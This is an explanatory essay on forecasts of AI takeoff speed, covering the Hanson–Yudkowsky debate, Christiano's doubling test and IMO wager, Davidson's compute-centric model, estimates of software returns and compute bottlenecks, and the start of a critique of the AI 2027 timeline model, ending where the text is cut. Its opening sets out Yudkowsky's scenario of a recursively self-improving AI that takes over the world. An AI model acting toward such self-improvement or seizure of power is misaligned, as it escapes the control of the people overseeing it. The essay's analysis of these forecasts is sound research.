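Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about AI takeoff on the blog Overcoming Bias, mostly in November and December 2008, and MIRI later published the debate as a 730-page ebook. In Haggstrom's (2013) summary of the scenario Yudkowsky defended, somebody builds an AI that is better than people at thinking in general, including at building AIs. That AI builds a smarter one, which does the same, and within perhaps weeks or hours the latest AI is smart enough to take over the world.

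Hanson, an economist, expected AI takeoff to be more like the agricultural and industrial revolutions. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he pictured many people improving many technologies, each making others possible, as gears led to steam engines and steam engines to railroads. This could still be fast. Hanson had suggested that after another jump in growth like those two, the world economy might double in weeks or months. But he doubted that a single project could get far ahead of everyone else.

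Yudkowsky preferred examples with a threshold, and he was still using them in 2021. One was the chimpanzee, which has most of a human's brain machinery but nowhere near a tenth of the human impact on the world. Another was a nuclear pile, where a tiny change in the design can determine whether the chain reaction dies out or explodes. If each neutron releases 0.999 new ones on average, a single neutron has about 0.00005 descendants after 10,000 generations. If each releases 1.001, a single neutron has about 22,000.

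Neither side could persuade the other, because an analogy comes with no rule for when it applies. Hanson could object that a nuclear pile runs on one physical process, while an economy needs thousands of separate skills and tools. Yudkowsky could reply that farmers and factory owners had the same brains as their ancestors, so we can't learn from their history what happens when brains themselves improve. Both answers are reasonable, but neither quantifies the effect it describes.

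Later events didn't settle the debate either. By 2021 Yudkowsky thought that systems such as AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at the board game Go, had gone even further in the direction he had argued for than he had predicted. But he noted that they had not surprised Hanson.

### From analogy to a ratio

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) proposed that each side write down a curve showing how much extra intelligence comes from more cognitive work, and say which curves it thought history had ruled out. He thought human evolution ruled out the most pessimistic ones, because natural selection had reached general intelligence by adding fairly few genes to something like a chimpanzee. But he mainly posed open questions and did not draw the curves.

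The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* compressed the problem into one line:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Bostrom did not estimate optimization power (the skilled effort put into improving the system) or recalcitrance (how hard the system is to improve).

The ratio still shows why estimates matter. Suppose an AI does all the work of improving itself, so that optimization power rises in step with its intelligence. Its initial pace of improvement, if it stayed constant, would double its intelligence in a year.

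| As intelligence doubles, recalcitrance... | Time to first doubling | Time to 1,000-fold improvement |
|---|---|---|
| halves | 6 months | 12 months |
| stays the same | 8 months | 6.9 years |
| doubles | 12 months | 999 years |

These cases look almost the same during the first doubling, but the top row shows the intelligence explosion Yudkowsky described, and the bottom row hardly counts as a takeoff.

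There was little evidence about which row is right, and it was hard to interpret. Computer chips improved exponentially for decades, which might suggest constant or falling recalcitrance, but *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* points out that the effort going into chips also grew exponentially. It cites a 2013 comparison of industries with steadily falling costs, in which production doubled faster than costs halved. Each halving of cost therefore required more than a doubling of production, which looks more like rising recalcitrance.

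### Christiano's doubling test

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a measurable line between slow and fast takeoff in his 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds". Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year interval before it first doubles over a one-year interval. Doubling in four years means growing about 19% a year, compared with 3% or 4% now, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would involve faster growth than the world economy has ever had.

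In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, a short post introducing the essay, Christiano wrote that the disagreement was mostly about what happens before powerful AI exists. He expected weaker AI to have radically transformed the world by then.

Unlike the analogies, the test has consequences that people can calculate. Someone who expects both a slow takeoff and a doubling of output during 2031 has to expect output to grow by an average of about 19% a year from 2027 to 2030. If they find that absurd, they have to give up either the date or the slow takeoff.

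In 2021 Yudkowsky accepted these terms. He was happy to argue that output would not double over four years before it first doubled in one year, as long as an AI consuming the solar system in a few days counted as a one-year doubling. But he thought output was a strange thing to measure, because an AI might design a vaccine in an hour instead of a day and the company would still wait years for permission to sell it. He therefore expected growth to stay near its trend until everybody suddenly died, so a forecaster could watch the growth figures for years without learning which of them was right.

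### What each of them expected

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) used a long text chat that September to try to find out where their views differed. Christiano expected AI to become gradually more useful in each field. Eventually it would double the overall speed of AI research. The next doubling might take six months, and the one after that three.

If the first doubling takes twelve months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into two years, so Christiano's smooth curve also ends abruptly. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* later compared this kind of progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep.

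Christiano also expected companies to have invested trillions of dollars by then, leaving few cheap ways to leap ahead. He argued that if one system could transform itself in a day, an earlier one could have done it in a month, and would have done it first. Yudkowsky thought the decisive system might be an odd prototype developed outside the main investment, like the Wright brothers' aeroplane. Somebody might spend $1 billion on the crucial approach before anybody else had spent $100 million on it. He asked where the company was that had 95% of Amazon's ideas before Amazon did and is now worth a tenth as much.

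Christiano conceded that he would be wrong if an AI was dismantling planets by 2025. His view depended on investment in AI coming first, so it was partly a view about timelines.

### The search for a bet

Yudkowsky repeatedly said that events had surprised people like Christiano. Christiano replied that nobody could claim this without having predicted something different beforehand, and he offered to bet on almost anything.

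| Subject | Christiano | Yudkowsky | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income from Codex, OpenAI's coding model | Perhaps under $10 million a year at first, then doubling yearly | Neither five years of stagnation nor a massive leap in two would surprise him much | Stagnation wouldn't surprise Christiano either |
| Machine translation | Value grows more like 2-fold than 10-fold a year | Use could jump suddenly | Yudkowsky was unsure that revenue would follow use |
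| The chipmaker Nvidia | Falls behind other companies exposed to AI | No prediction | Christiano was betting against the market, not Yudkowsky |
| World output growing 10% in one year | Very likely before any catastrophe | Possible, and a point for Christiano if it happened | Yudkowsky could win only when the world ended |

Nvidia went on to become the world's most valuable company. This counts against Christiano's forecast, but Yudkowsky gets no credit for it.

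Yudkowsky also named three events that seemed more likely on Christiano's view than on his own: ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year, a $10 trillion training run, and a four-year doubling of the world economy before the end. Christiano didn't expect the first, and didn't expect the second until people had already faced the main danger from AI. The two actually disagreed only about the economic doubling. Yudkowsky had read Christiano's essay line by line and still misjudged what it implied about two of the three events, which is some evidence that prose alone was not conveying the view.

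### The Math Olympiad wager

In November 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano finally found a near-term disagreement in the comments. It concerned the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for high-school students. Christiano first put the chance of an AI winning gold by the end of 2025 at under 4%. Yudkowsky put it at at least 16%, after seeing that forecasters on Metaculus gave a related challenge about 8%. Christiano then looked at past problems and medal cutoffs and raised his estimate to 8%.

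Christiano and Yudkowsky bet credibility instead of money on whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Under the scoring in Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Yudkowsky would gain one bit if an AI won gold, because he had given that outcome twice the probability Christiano had. If none did, Christiano would gain only about an eighth of a bit, the base-2 logarithm of his 92% probability for that outcome divided by Yudkowsky's 84%. Christiano would need about eight such wins to make up for one loss.

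Christiano also wrote down how a gold medal would change his other beliefs. His probability of transformative AI by 2040 might rise from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%. Because he gave a gold medal only an 8% chance, consistency required that if there was no gold medal, as he expected, he should lower his probability of a hard takeoff only slightly, from 30% to about 28%.

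Yudkowsky won the wager with Christiano in July 2025. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) reports that systems from both companies scored 35 points out of 42, exactly the threshold for gold. The IMO's president confirmed Google's score, and a commenter on the wager wrote that Christiano had conceded.

The result is weaker evidence about takeoff than those numbers suggest. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the year's problems were unusually uneven in difficulty. The five that the systems solved were no harder than ones AI could already do, and the sixth was far harder than anything an AI had solved. With a more typical set, the same systems might have missed gold. Christiano had foreseen this kind of luck, and had separately put a 4% chance on an AI solving the hardest problem, which neither system did.

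Some of his error also had little to do with AI. Before the 2025 contest, he commented on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* that he had started out too confident because people overestimate how hard the tasks in their own field are. He had competed in the IMO himself. But he added that progress in AI mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected, so he had underestimated that too.

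Christiano had warned in 2022 that the wager had little bearing on his main dispute with Yudkowsky. He expected smooth progress in crowded fields, but few people had invested in proving theorems by machine, so a sudden leap there was compatible with his theory. One reader thought that a win for Yudkowsky should raise his credibility relative to Christiano's by about 5%, rather than double it, because neither man had studied the question for long. Christiano largely agreed.

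### Why so little was testable

Yudkowsky summed up his story as "business as usual until the world starts to end sharply", while Christiano expected business as usual to keep accelerating. Both would forecast the next few years by extending the same straight trend lines.

Yudkowsky also gave modest probabilities to many surprising events, so he would lose little if any one of them failed to happen. He doubted that he and Christiano could find a five-year prediction to which he gave 75% and Christiano gave 25%. Christiano suggested collecting several events to which Yudkowsky gave 20% and Christiano gave 5%, and scoring them together. That could have worked, but both of them had to give probabilities for several events, and they did so for only one.

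Christiano and Yudkowsky also couldn't agree on what to plot. Christiano proposed measuring how quickly the compute needed for a fixed task falls. Yudkowsky thought this would be interesting to know but not obviously relevant to anything important. Two commenters then had much the same argument about GPT-3. Matthew Barnett plotted how well language models predicted a standard collection of text, and found GPT-3 only a year or two ahead of the trend. The writer Gwern replied that GPT-3's impact had nothing to do with that score. It came from the model's surprising new abilities, Gwern argued, and nobody knew where on the smooth curve such abilities would appear.

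When Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky continued the discussion a few days later, Christiano asked Yudkowsky to guess how chess programs had improved over time, and whether neural networks had caused a visible jump. This is a better test than waiting to see how AI takeoff goes, because the record of older technologies is already complete, but it is a weaker test than a forecast. Christiano himself had said that he shouldn't get much credit for explaining AlphaGo after the fact.

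### What nobody had put a number on

Christiano's sequence of twelve, six and three months depends on several quantities that neither he nor Yudkowsky estimated. Davidson's 2023 model later turned these quantities into settings.

One question was how much it would help to automate only part of research. Yudkowsky asked whether Christiano's prediction would fail if AI sped up everything except journal editors. Christiano answered that his prediction was about total output, given whatever bottlenecks exist in practice, but he didn't say how large they would be. If AI does 90% of the work ten times faster and the remaining 10% still happens at the old speed, research goes only about five times faster. Even infinitely fast AI would make it only ten times faster, unless researchers found ways to avoid the slow part.

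The sequence also assumes that ideas don't get harder to find. Research that is twice as fast finishes the next doubling in half the time only if that doubling takes the same amount of work as the last. If each doubling takes twice as much work as the last, every doubling takes 12 months and growth never accelerates. If each takes three times as much, the doublings take 12, 18 and 27 months, and growth slows.

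Yudkowsky imagined an AI becoming smarter by running on a hundred times as many chips, and Christiano imagined trillions of dollars going into making more of them. Neither worked out what would happen if the number of AI researchers grew much faster than the supply of chips they needed for experiments. If those experiments are essential, progress can go only about as fast as factories produce chips, but if better ideas can replace most experiments, a whole takeoff could happen on existing chips.

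## What changed when takeoff was given parameters?

Davidson's 2023 model put numbers on most of the quantities that Christiano and Yudkowsky had left open. It extends Cotra's model and treats takeoff as a journey whose duration in years is a distance divided by a speed.

The distance is the gap in effective compute between training an AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks and training one that could do all of them. "Readily" means that businesses would profit from adopting the AI and could do so within a year if they prioritized it. Davidson calls the 20% starting point fairly arbitrary. A single success such as self-driving might be enough to reach 5%, and by 50% AI might already be transforming the economy.

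Nobody could measure this gap in 2023, so Davidson collected indirect evidence. Among people, a brain that is 10% larger goes with about 5 more IQ points. If each further 10% added the same amount, a brain ten times larger would add about 120 points, which suggests a gap of roughly two orders of magnitude. Comparisons with chimpanzees, which Yudkowsky often uses, support similar arguments. Language models suggest a wider gap. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times larger than GPT-2's, and Davidson guessed that two more jumps of that size, about five orders of magnitude in total, might be needed. His best guess for the gap was four orders of magnitude, and he thought anything from one to eight was plausible.

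Developers cross the gap through better software, cheaper computing and more spending on the largest training run. Without any help from AI, Davidson expected these to add about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year at first, falling to 0.4 once the largest run was using the biggest feasible share of the world's AI chips. At an average of 0.5, takeoff would last eight years.

AI that can do some research tasks shortens this. If it automates half of them, researchers can concentrate on the other half, which at least doubles the pace. AI can also do far more of its own half than people did, and Davidson guessed that this could multiply the pace by up to four again. Automating a share *x* of the tasks multiplies the pace by something between 1/(1 − *x*) and the cube of that. In the earlier bottleneck example, AI that did 90% of research infinitely fast made the whole only ten times faster. Under Davidson's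 formula, tenfold is the minimum and a thousandfold the maximum, because people move to the remaining tasks and extra work on one task partly makes up for a shortage on another. The cube is a guess based on weakly relevant evidence, but it gives Yudkowsky's question about journal editors a numerical answer that people can dispute.

Faster research improves both software and chips. AI also makes the economy grow, which leaves more money for training. The estimate changed a lot as Davidson added these effects.

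| Version | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|
| Gap divided by average speed, no help from AI | 8 years |
| More detailed model of investment, no help from AI | 12 years |
| The same model with AI helping | 5 years |
| Median of the Monte Carlo simulation | 2.9 years |

Epoch AI wrote the code and ran 10,000 simulations. Takeoff lasted less than 0.8 years in a tenth of them and more than 12.5 years in another tenth. Part of the drop from 5 years to 2.9 came from discarding draws that implied AI was already automating more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research. Draws with a wide gap were more likely to fail that check, so the median gap shrank from 4 orders of magnitude to 3.3.

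In his all-things-considered forecast, Davidson kept the median at 3 years but widened the range to 0.3–20 years. He lengthened most takeoffs because the model leaves out delays in putting AI to use. He also added about ten percentage points to the chance of a takeoff shorter than a year, mostly because AI might improve in a sudden jump, which the model can't produce. Davidson therefore used judgement to account for the odd prototype that Yudkowsky expected, and none of the research behind the parameters addresses it.

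### What moved the answer

When Davidson varied one input at a time, the compute needed to train human-level AI mattered most, followed by the size of the gap, the penalty for having many researchers work in parallel, and the returns to software research. Cotra had derived the compute requirement from brains, genomes and worms. Centring the distribution for this input on 10³¹ operations instead of 10³⁶ shortened the median takeoff to 1.7 years and moved the median date for full automation from 2043 to 2033. Crox's later rescoring also lowered this input and moved the date to about 2030.

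The model also shows that some combinations of beliefs don't fit together. Someone might expect AI to generate tens of trillions of dollars a year before it reaches human level, expect human-level AI to need only a moderate amount of compute, and expect decades to pass between the two. Davidson argues that these beliefs are very hard to hold together, because that much revenue would attract enough investment, and speed up research enough, for developers to reach a moderate compute requirement within about ten years. His argument still relies on his equations, but anyone who holds all three beliefs can now see which step they need to dispute.

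His results also allow a rough check against Christiano's doubling test. Five years before full automation, the median results have world output doubling every 8.4 years. Two years before, the doubling time is 2.4 years, and one year before, it is 0.7 years. Interpolating between these figures puts the end of the first four-year doubling only about nine months before the first one-year doubling. The forecast is therefore close to Christiano's line between slow and fast takeoff, and even a takeoff on the slow side of that line can be alarmingly quick.

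One reviewer of *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* called its model "still (unfortunately)" the best model of takeoff in the world. Trent Kannegieter wrote a review of it with five arguments for later dates, which Davidson encouraged Kannegieter to publish.

### Can software speed itself up?

Davidson expected the step from human-level AI to superintelligence to take less than a year, mainly because AI would improve its own software. This claim needs much less machinery than the full model. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software and *E* the amount of research effort. Then

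growth rate of *A* = constant × *E*^λ × *A*^(−β)

The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. If it is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 1.4 times faster, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If it is 0.5, each doubling of efficiency cuts the growth rate by about 29% with effort held constant.

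If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, software that is twice as efficient lets twice as many AI researchers run, so *E* rises in proportion to *A*. The growth rate is then proportional to *A*^(λ−β). With *r* = λ/β, the exponent is β(*r* − 1), so each doubling of *A* takes 2^(β(1−*r*)) times as long as the one before. The doublings get longer if *r* is below 1, but if *r* is above 1 they get shorter and progress accelerates without any new chips.

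The table uses β = 0.5 and a first doubling time of one month, which was Davidson's upper guess for the period just after human-level AI.

| *r* | Each doubling compared with the last | Time to 1,000-fold | Time to 1,000,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.93 times as long | 7.5 months | 11 months |
| 1.0 | The same | 10 months | 20 months |
| 0.7 | 1.11 times as long | 17 months | 5.3 years |

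Debates about an intelligence explosion are usually about whether *r* exceeds 1. That threshold matters most in the long run, since at *r* = 1.2 infinitely many doublings fit into about 15 months. But the first thousandfold improvement takes only nine and a half months longer at *r* = 0.7 than at *r* = 1.2. The speed of the first doubling matters at least as much, and it depends on how many AI researchers the chips can run on the first day.

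### What the record says about *r*

No one has yet observed AI doing all the research, so the estimates come from periods when people did it. If effort and efficiency both grew steadily, the equation implies that *r* is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort, or the number of times efficiency doubled for each doubling of effort.

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) fitted the equation to five kinds of software, of which the chess program Stockfish had the best data. The research organisation Forethought published two reports in 2025, one by Daniel Eth and Davidson and the other by Davidson and Tom Houlden. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, by Anson Ho and Whitfill, added figures for language models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collected several of these estimates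 and made another.

| Software | Best estimate of *r* | Range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho |
| Computer vision | – | 0.82–2.42 | Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | – | 0.46–3.67 | Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho |
| Logic-puzzle solvers | – | 1.28–6.90 | Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho |
| Linear programming | – | 0.25–3.10 | Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho |
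| Several fields | – | 1–4 | Eth and Davidson |
| Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | Davidson and Houlden |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | Tadepalli |

Most of the ranges include 1, so the estimates don't show whether software progress would accelerate. Computer chess has the best data and is the only field with a best estimate below 1. Chess programs may be a poor guide to language models, but image recognition may be too.

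Some of the higher figures may also be overestimates. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho warn that simply dividing one growth rate by the other overestimates returns, probably by a lot in the case of chess. Tadepalli's 1.07 comes from this kind of division, and so does Eth and Davidson's range, according to Tadepalli's summary. Because 1.07 is so close to 1, a better method could easily give an estimate below 1.

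Epoch AI's *GATE* model uses one of these numbers, *r*, in a larger calculation that combines AI research, investment in computing and automation across the economy. The AI Futures Project reports that GATE's median settings give human-level AI in 2034. The default for *r* is 1.25, which GATE's documentation takes from the same survey that found 0.83 for chess. The documentation then divides a λ of 0.4 by 1.25 to get a β of 0.32. But the next entry, on the productivity of research, uses 0.14 for λ, which with the same β would make *r* only 0.44. One of the two entries is presumably a mistake. Any reader can see the mismatch because Epoch AI published both calculations, and a difference this large in *r* could reverse the conclusion.

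### Would a shortage of chips stop it?

The equation treats research effort as a single quantity, but AI researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. A million AI researchers sharing a fixed stock of chips might spend most of their time waiting for experiments.

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily one input can replace another. If σ is 2 and wages rise by 10% relative to the price of computing, a company will use about 20% more computing per researcher. When σ is above 1, enough of one input can make up for a shortage of the other, but when it is below 1, the scarce input limits the pace of progress. If both inputs count equally today, that limit is 2^(σ/(1−σ)) times the current pace.

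| σ | Fastest possible progress with today's chips |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times today's pace |
| 0.71 | 6 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.91 | 1,000 times |
| 1 | No ceiling |

Epoch AI had argued that there was no good estimate of σ for AI research, but that US manufacturing gave some indication. One study there had found a σ of about 0.7 between labour and capital. At that value, Epoch expected an explosion to end before software became even ten times more efficient. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2025) replied that σ for AI research was more likely between 0.83 and 1. He doubted that unlimited superintelligent researchers could speed up progress only sixfold, since they could design better experiments, run smaller ones and stop failing ones early. He also pointed out that in the manufacturing studies the ratio of labour to capital varies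 by a factor of about two, while an explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude.

Davidson's most important reply is that research is limited by the number of experiments, and chips are only a means of running them. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on AI of a given ability, so the limit rises as software improves. A skeptic can answer that researchers learn something useful only from experiments close to the size of the largest training runs, and better software doesn't provide more of those. Davidson replied that the largest runs had grown faster than the world's supply of chips, so the number of such experiments had fallen over the past decade, yet algorithms had kept improving.

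A commenter added that computing for experiments had grown by about eight orders of magnitude in 13 years, while human effort had grown by only three or four. If σ were well below 1, the lack of researchers should have become a severe bottleneck by now. Davidson found this a compelling argument against the simple formula and became more confident that σ was above 0.83. But the price of computing fell sharply over those years, so companies would have bought far more of it per researcher even if the two were poor substitutes. Estimating σ requires comparing the change in the ratio of computing to researchers with the change in their prices.

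Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, did this for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, using 27 yearly observations from between 2014 and 2024. They first worked out that if σ is above 1, software can accelerate whenever *r* exceeds 1. If σ is below 1, software can accelerate only if ideas get easier to find as it improves, in which case human researchers could have produced an explosion without AI. They consider that fairly implausible.

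Treating computing power itself as the second input gave an estimate of 2.58 for σ, which makes computing power a good substitute for researchers. Counting experiments near the size of the largest training runs instead gave −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. Both estimates used the same data. As computing got cheaper, companies bought more of it per employee, which suggests that it can replace researchers. But the largest training runs grew so quickly that the price of one full-sized experiment rose faster than wages, and companies kept paying it, which suggests that researchers can't replace those experiments.

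Neither result is strong. Whitfill and Wu had a figure for OpenAI's research computing in 2024, about a third of what it used for training, and applied the same fraction to every company and year. That fixes the number of full-sized experiments by assumption, so the second estimate contains no information about how that number changed. They warn that the estimate could be badly wrong for this reason. The first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, on the other side of the threshold, when they calculated computing prices differently, although they describe their robustness checks as leaving the conclusions qualitatively unchanged.

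If σ is exactly 1, there is no ceiling, but extra researchers help less than *r* alone would imply. With equal weight on researchers and computing, *r* would have to exceed 2 for an explosion, which means that software efficiency must have grown faster than the product of the two inputs. Staff at leading AI companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year since ChatGPT. If computing for experiments grew 5-fold a year, as training compute did, the threshold is a 12-fold yearly improvement in software. Epoch AI's best guess of 10-fold falls slightly short on this rough calculation, but a slightly different guess at any of the three rates would be enough to imply an explosion.

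### A second condition

Tadepalli objects to a different simplification. If *E* simply counts research effort, then enough first-year computer science students could together do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and divides AI's contribution into capability, the share of research tasks AI can do, and efficiency, the amount of work it does per unit of computing on those tasks.

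In this model, an explosion requires AI's efficiency and capability to both improve fast enough. If only efficiency does, AI finishes its own tasks quickly but then has to wait for people to finish theirs. If only capability does, the same computing power has to cover more and more tasks.

Tadepalli measured capability using METR's time horizons, which had doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and estimated from the lengths of METR's test tasks that each doubling automates about 60% of the research work that still needs people. After Tadepalli removed the part of this growth that came from bigger training runs, the capability version of *r* was 3.45, far above the threshold of 1, while the efficiency version was only just above it at 1.07. Both conditions held in 49% of draws in a Monte Carlo simulation.

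Tadepalli warns that 49% is only the share of draws from ranges chosen to cover the published evidence, not the probability of an explosion. The more useful result is that learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty, while learning all the other inputs together would remove 24%. Tadepalli combined four sources for that rate. Three give between 2.5-fold and 3.2-fold a year, and the fourth, which counts only improvements that help equally at every scale, gives 1.1-fold. Using only the lowest would give an *r* of 0.1, and using only the highest would give 1.4. Epoch AI's 10-fold figure, which is for training rather than running AI, would give 2.7.

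With inputs this uncertain, the model's precise outputs can mislead. Tadepalli calculates that, at the central estimate, a policy that lowered efficiency returns by about 6% would rule out an explosion. But at the top of the range the cut would have to be 60%, and at the bottom no policy would be needed. Tadepalli acknowledges that the size of the cut depends on the true rate, but someone who read only the 6% figure would think the decision was much easier than it is.

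The model also leaves out computing for experiments, the subject of the dispute between Davidson and Epoch AI, so it can't be used to tell whether a shortage of chips would stop an explosion. In the model, AI never automates research completely. Nor does AI ever have better judgement than any human about which experiments to run, and that judgement drives the fastest takeoffs in the AI Futures Project's model. Other economists published further models in 2026. One, by Davidson and three colleagues, follows feedback between AI and the rest of the economy. In another, by Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty, research is like picking apples that AI can reach only up to a certain height.

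### Critics who reject the curve

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that the hypothesis deserves this much modelling. In "Against the Singularity Hypothesis", he argues that its defenders assume sustained, accelerating growth in intelligence without nearly enough evidence for such an extraordinary claim. The equations include some of his reasons. The parameter β represents ideas getting harder to find, and σ describes how slow steps hold up fast ones. He also points to physical limits, which would eventually stop the growth in any of these models.

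He also argues that in fields such as chess, exponential growth in computing has produced only roughly linear gains in performance. This is harder to fit into the equation, because *A* measures efficiency, and software that is a thousand times more efficient is not a thousand times more intelligent. Even if *r* is 1.2, the calculation doesn't show how much better the resulting AI would be at anything. Supporters can reply that steady gains would still arrive faster and faster if the doublings did, and that a thousand times as many AI researchers would matter even if none of them got smarter. That is a reasonable defence of rapid progress, but it doesn't show that AI would soon be vastly more intelligent than people.

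In *State of play of AI progress*, Nathan Lambert rejects the idea that a single line can sum up intelligence. He expects AI to become reliable at many tasks where it used to succeed only 1–5% of the time, while software work as a whole still faces much the same constraints. Someone who agrees with him would object to *A* itself, so a better estimate of *r* would not change their mind.

### What became measurable, and who moved

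In 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky had only analogies to support their arguments about whether improvements in intelligence would make further improvements easier. For software, the question is now whether *r* is greater than 1. This is progress, because researchers can estimate *r* from records, though the estimates are close enough to 1 that better data could change the answer.

The distance between useful AI and human-level AI is also a quantity, though so far people have mostly guessed it. It should get easier to measure as AI takes over more work. In 2026 Marina Favaro and Phillie Wright sorted Anthropic's research and development into 378 kinds of task and rated how far AI had automated each. They published only totals, so Tadepalli couldn't use the ratings.

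The argument over bottlenecks is now mostly about which equation to use. Whitfill and Wu got two different answers because they counted different things as the second input, and more data of the same kind wouldn't show which choice is right. The underlying question is how small an experiment can be and still predict what will happen in a full-sized training run. Ho and Whitfill argue that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realize, and that experiments are the best way to improve it. An AI company could run such a test today.

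Two parts of the old debate hardly appear in these models. Davidson gave about a 6% chance to a large, sudden jump in ability around the human level, but that figure isn't part of his equations. Because his model follows the largest training run in the world, it also doesn't address Hanson's doubt that one project could get far ahead of everyone else.

A few people did change their position. Davidson wrote that building the model had raised his probability of human-level AI by 2060, because even if the final requirement is very high, weaker AI might speed up the research needed to reach it. In 2025 he conceded that his report with Eth had probably been a little too optimistic in setting σ to 1. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander described Davidson's forecast "as penance" for having called this kind of takeoff slow. Alexander mainly changed his vocabulary, but the word "slow" had made three years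 sound like a comfortable amount of time.

Davidson thanked Christiano and Yudkowsky for feedback on the report, but the report doesn't record either of them changing his mind. Yudkowsky had little reason to, since the model assumes that AI improves continuously, which he disputed. Davidson's exchange with Epoch AI was more productive, but after several pages of argument about σ, he still found it hard to tell whether they disagreed about the conclusion. To find out, he defined an explosion as effective compute growing by at least five orders of magnitude within a year, without more hardware, and put the chance of one at 10–40%.

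## Could an outsider check the AI 2027 timeline model?

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI takes over AI research in 2027 and soon becomes superintelligent. Lifland said in an AXRP interview, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that the group knew of no good scenario that tried to follow events all the way through. The group also published five research supplements, including a timeline model with public code. That June, titotal's *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025) criticized the model in detail. titotal is a computational physicist who claims no expertise in AI, so the critique is a fair test of whether an outsider can check such a model.

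### What the authors published

The model forecasts when a "superhuman coder" will arrive. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defines this as an AI that a company could run as 30 agents for each of its research engineers, using 5% of the company's compute. Each agent must do coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer, but it doesn't have to decide which experiments are worth running.

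The time-horizon method extrapolates from METR's data on AI's time horizon, the length of tasks it can complete. In early 2025 the time horizon was 15 minutes at an 80% success rate. It had doubled about every 7 months since 2019, but about every 3.5 months since 2024. Lifland and Jurkovic chose a doubling time of 4.5 months, with a range of 2.5 to 9. They also had to guess what time horizon a superhuman coder needs. Jurkovic's median was a month and a half of work. Lifland's was ten years, with a range from one month to 1,200 years.

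Lifland gave more weight to the benchmarks-and-gaps method. It starts from the date when AI matches the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, and adds time for each remaining gap between those tasks and real work. Three professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch also contributed estimates. The table gives median gaps in months of progress at the 2024 rate.

| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
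|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without ready-made feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several projects at once | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Specialist skills | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything overlooked | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

FutureSearch expected AI to master longer tasks sooner than the other two forecasters did, but expected every other gap to take longer to close. Its forecast date was years later, and an outsider can see which rows explain the difference.

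For both methods, a Monte Carlo simulation draws most of the inputs from ranges like these. The forecasters then adjusted the results by judgement.

| Median date for a superhuman coder | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon method | 2027 | 2027 | – |
| Benchmarks-and-gaps method | 2028 | 2027 | 2032 |
| All-things-considered forecast | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 |

FutureSearch explained in *Superhuman coding in AI 2027* that it added about a year because governments might intervene, companies might stumble, and companies might not make superhuman coders their top priority. Lifland added two years to the preferred method's result. titotal left the all-things-considered forecasts out of the audit because the forecasters had published almost nothing about how they reached them.

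None of these final medians is 2027. The authors considered 2027 the most likely single year, and the most likely year falls before the median when a forecast has a long tail of late dates. Kokotajlo later recalled that the group set the story in 2027 when that was his median. Further modelling and new evidence moved his median to 2028, but rewriting the story would have taken too long. By his account, the group used the timeline model mostly to check the story, but would have rewritten the story if the model had made 2027 look implausible.

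### Forty-five months to infinity

Lifland and Jurkovic weren't sure that the doubling time would stay constant. Lifland gave a 45% chance that it would, a 45% chance that it would keep shrinking and a 10% chance that it would keep growing. Jurkovic's figures were similar. In the shrinking case, which they called superexponential, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. titotal worked out what this implies. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the total time in months for all the doublings is

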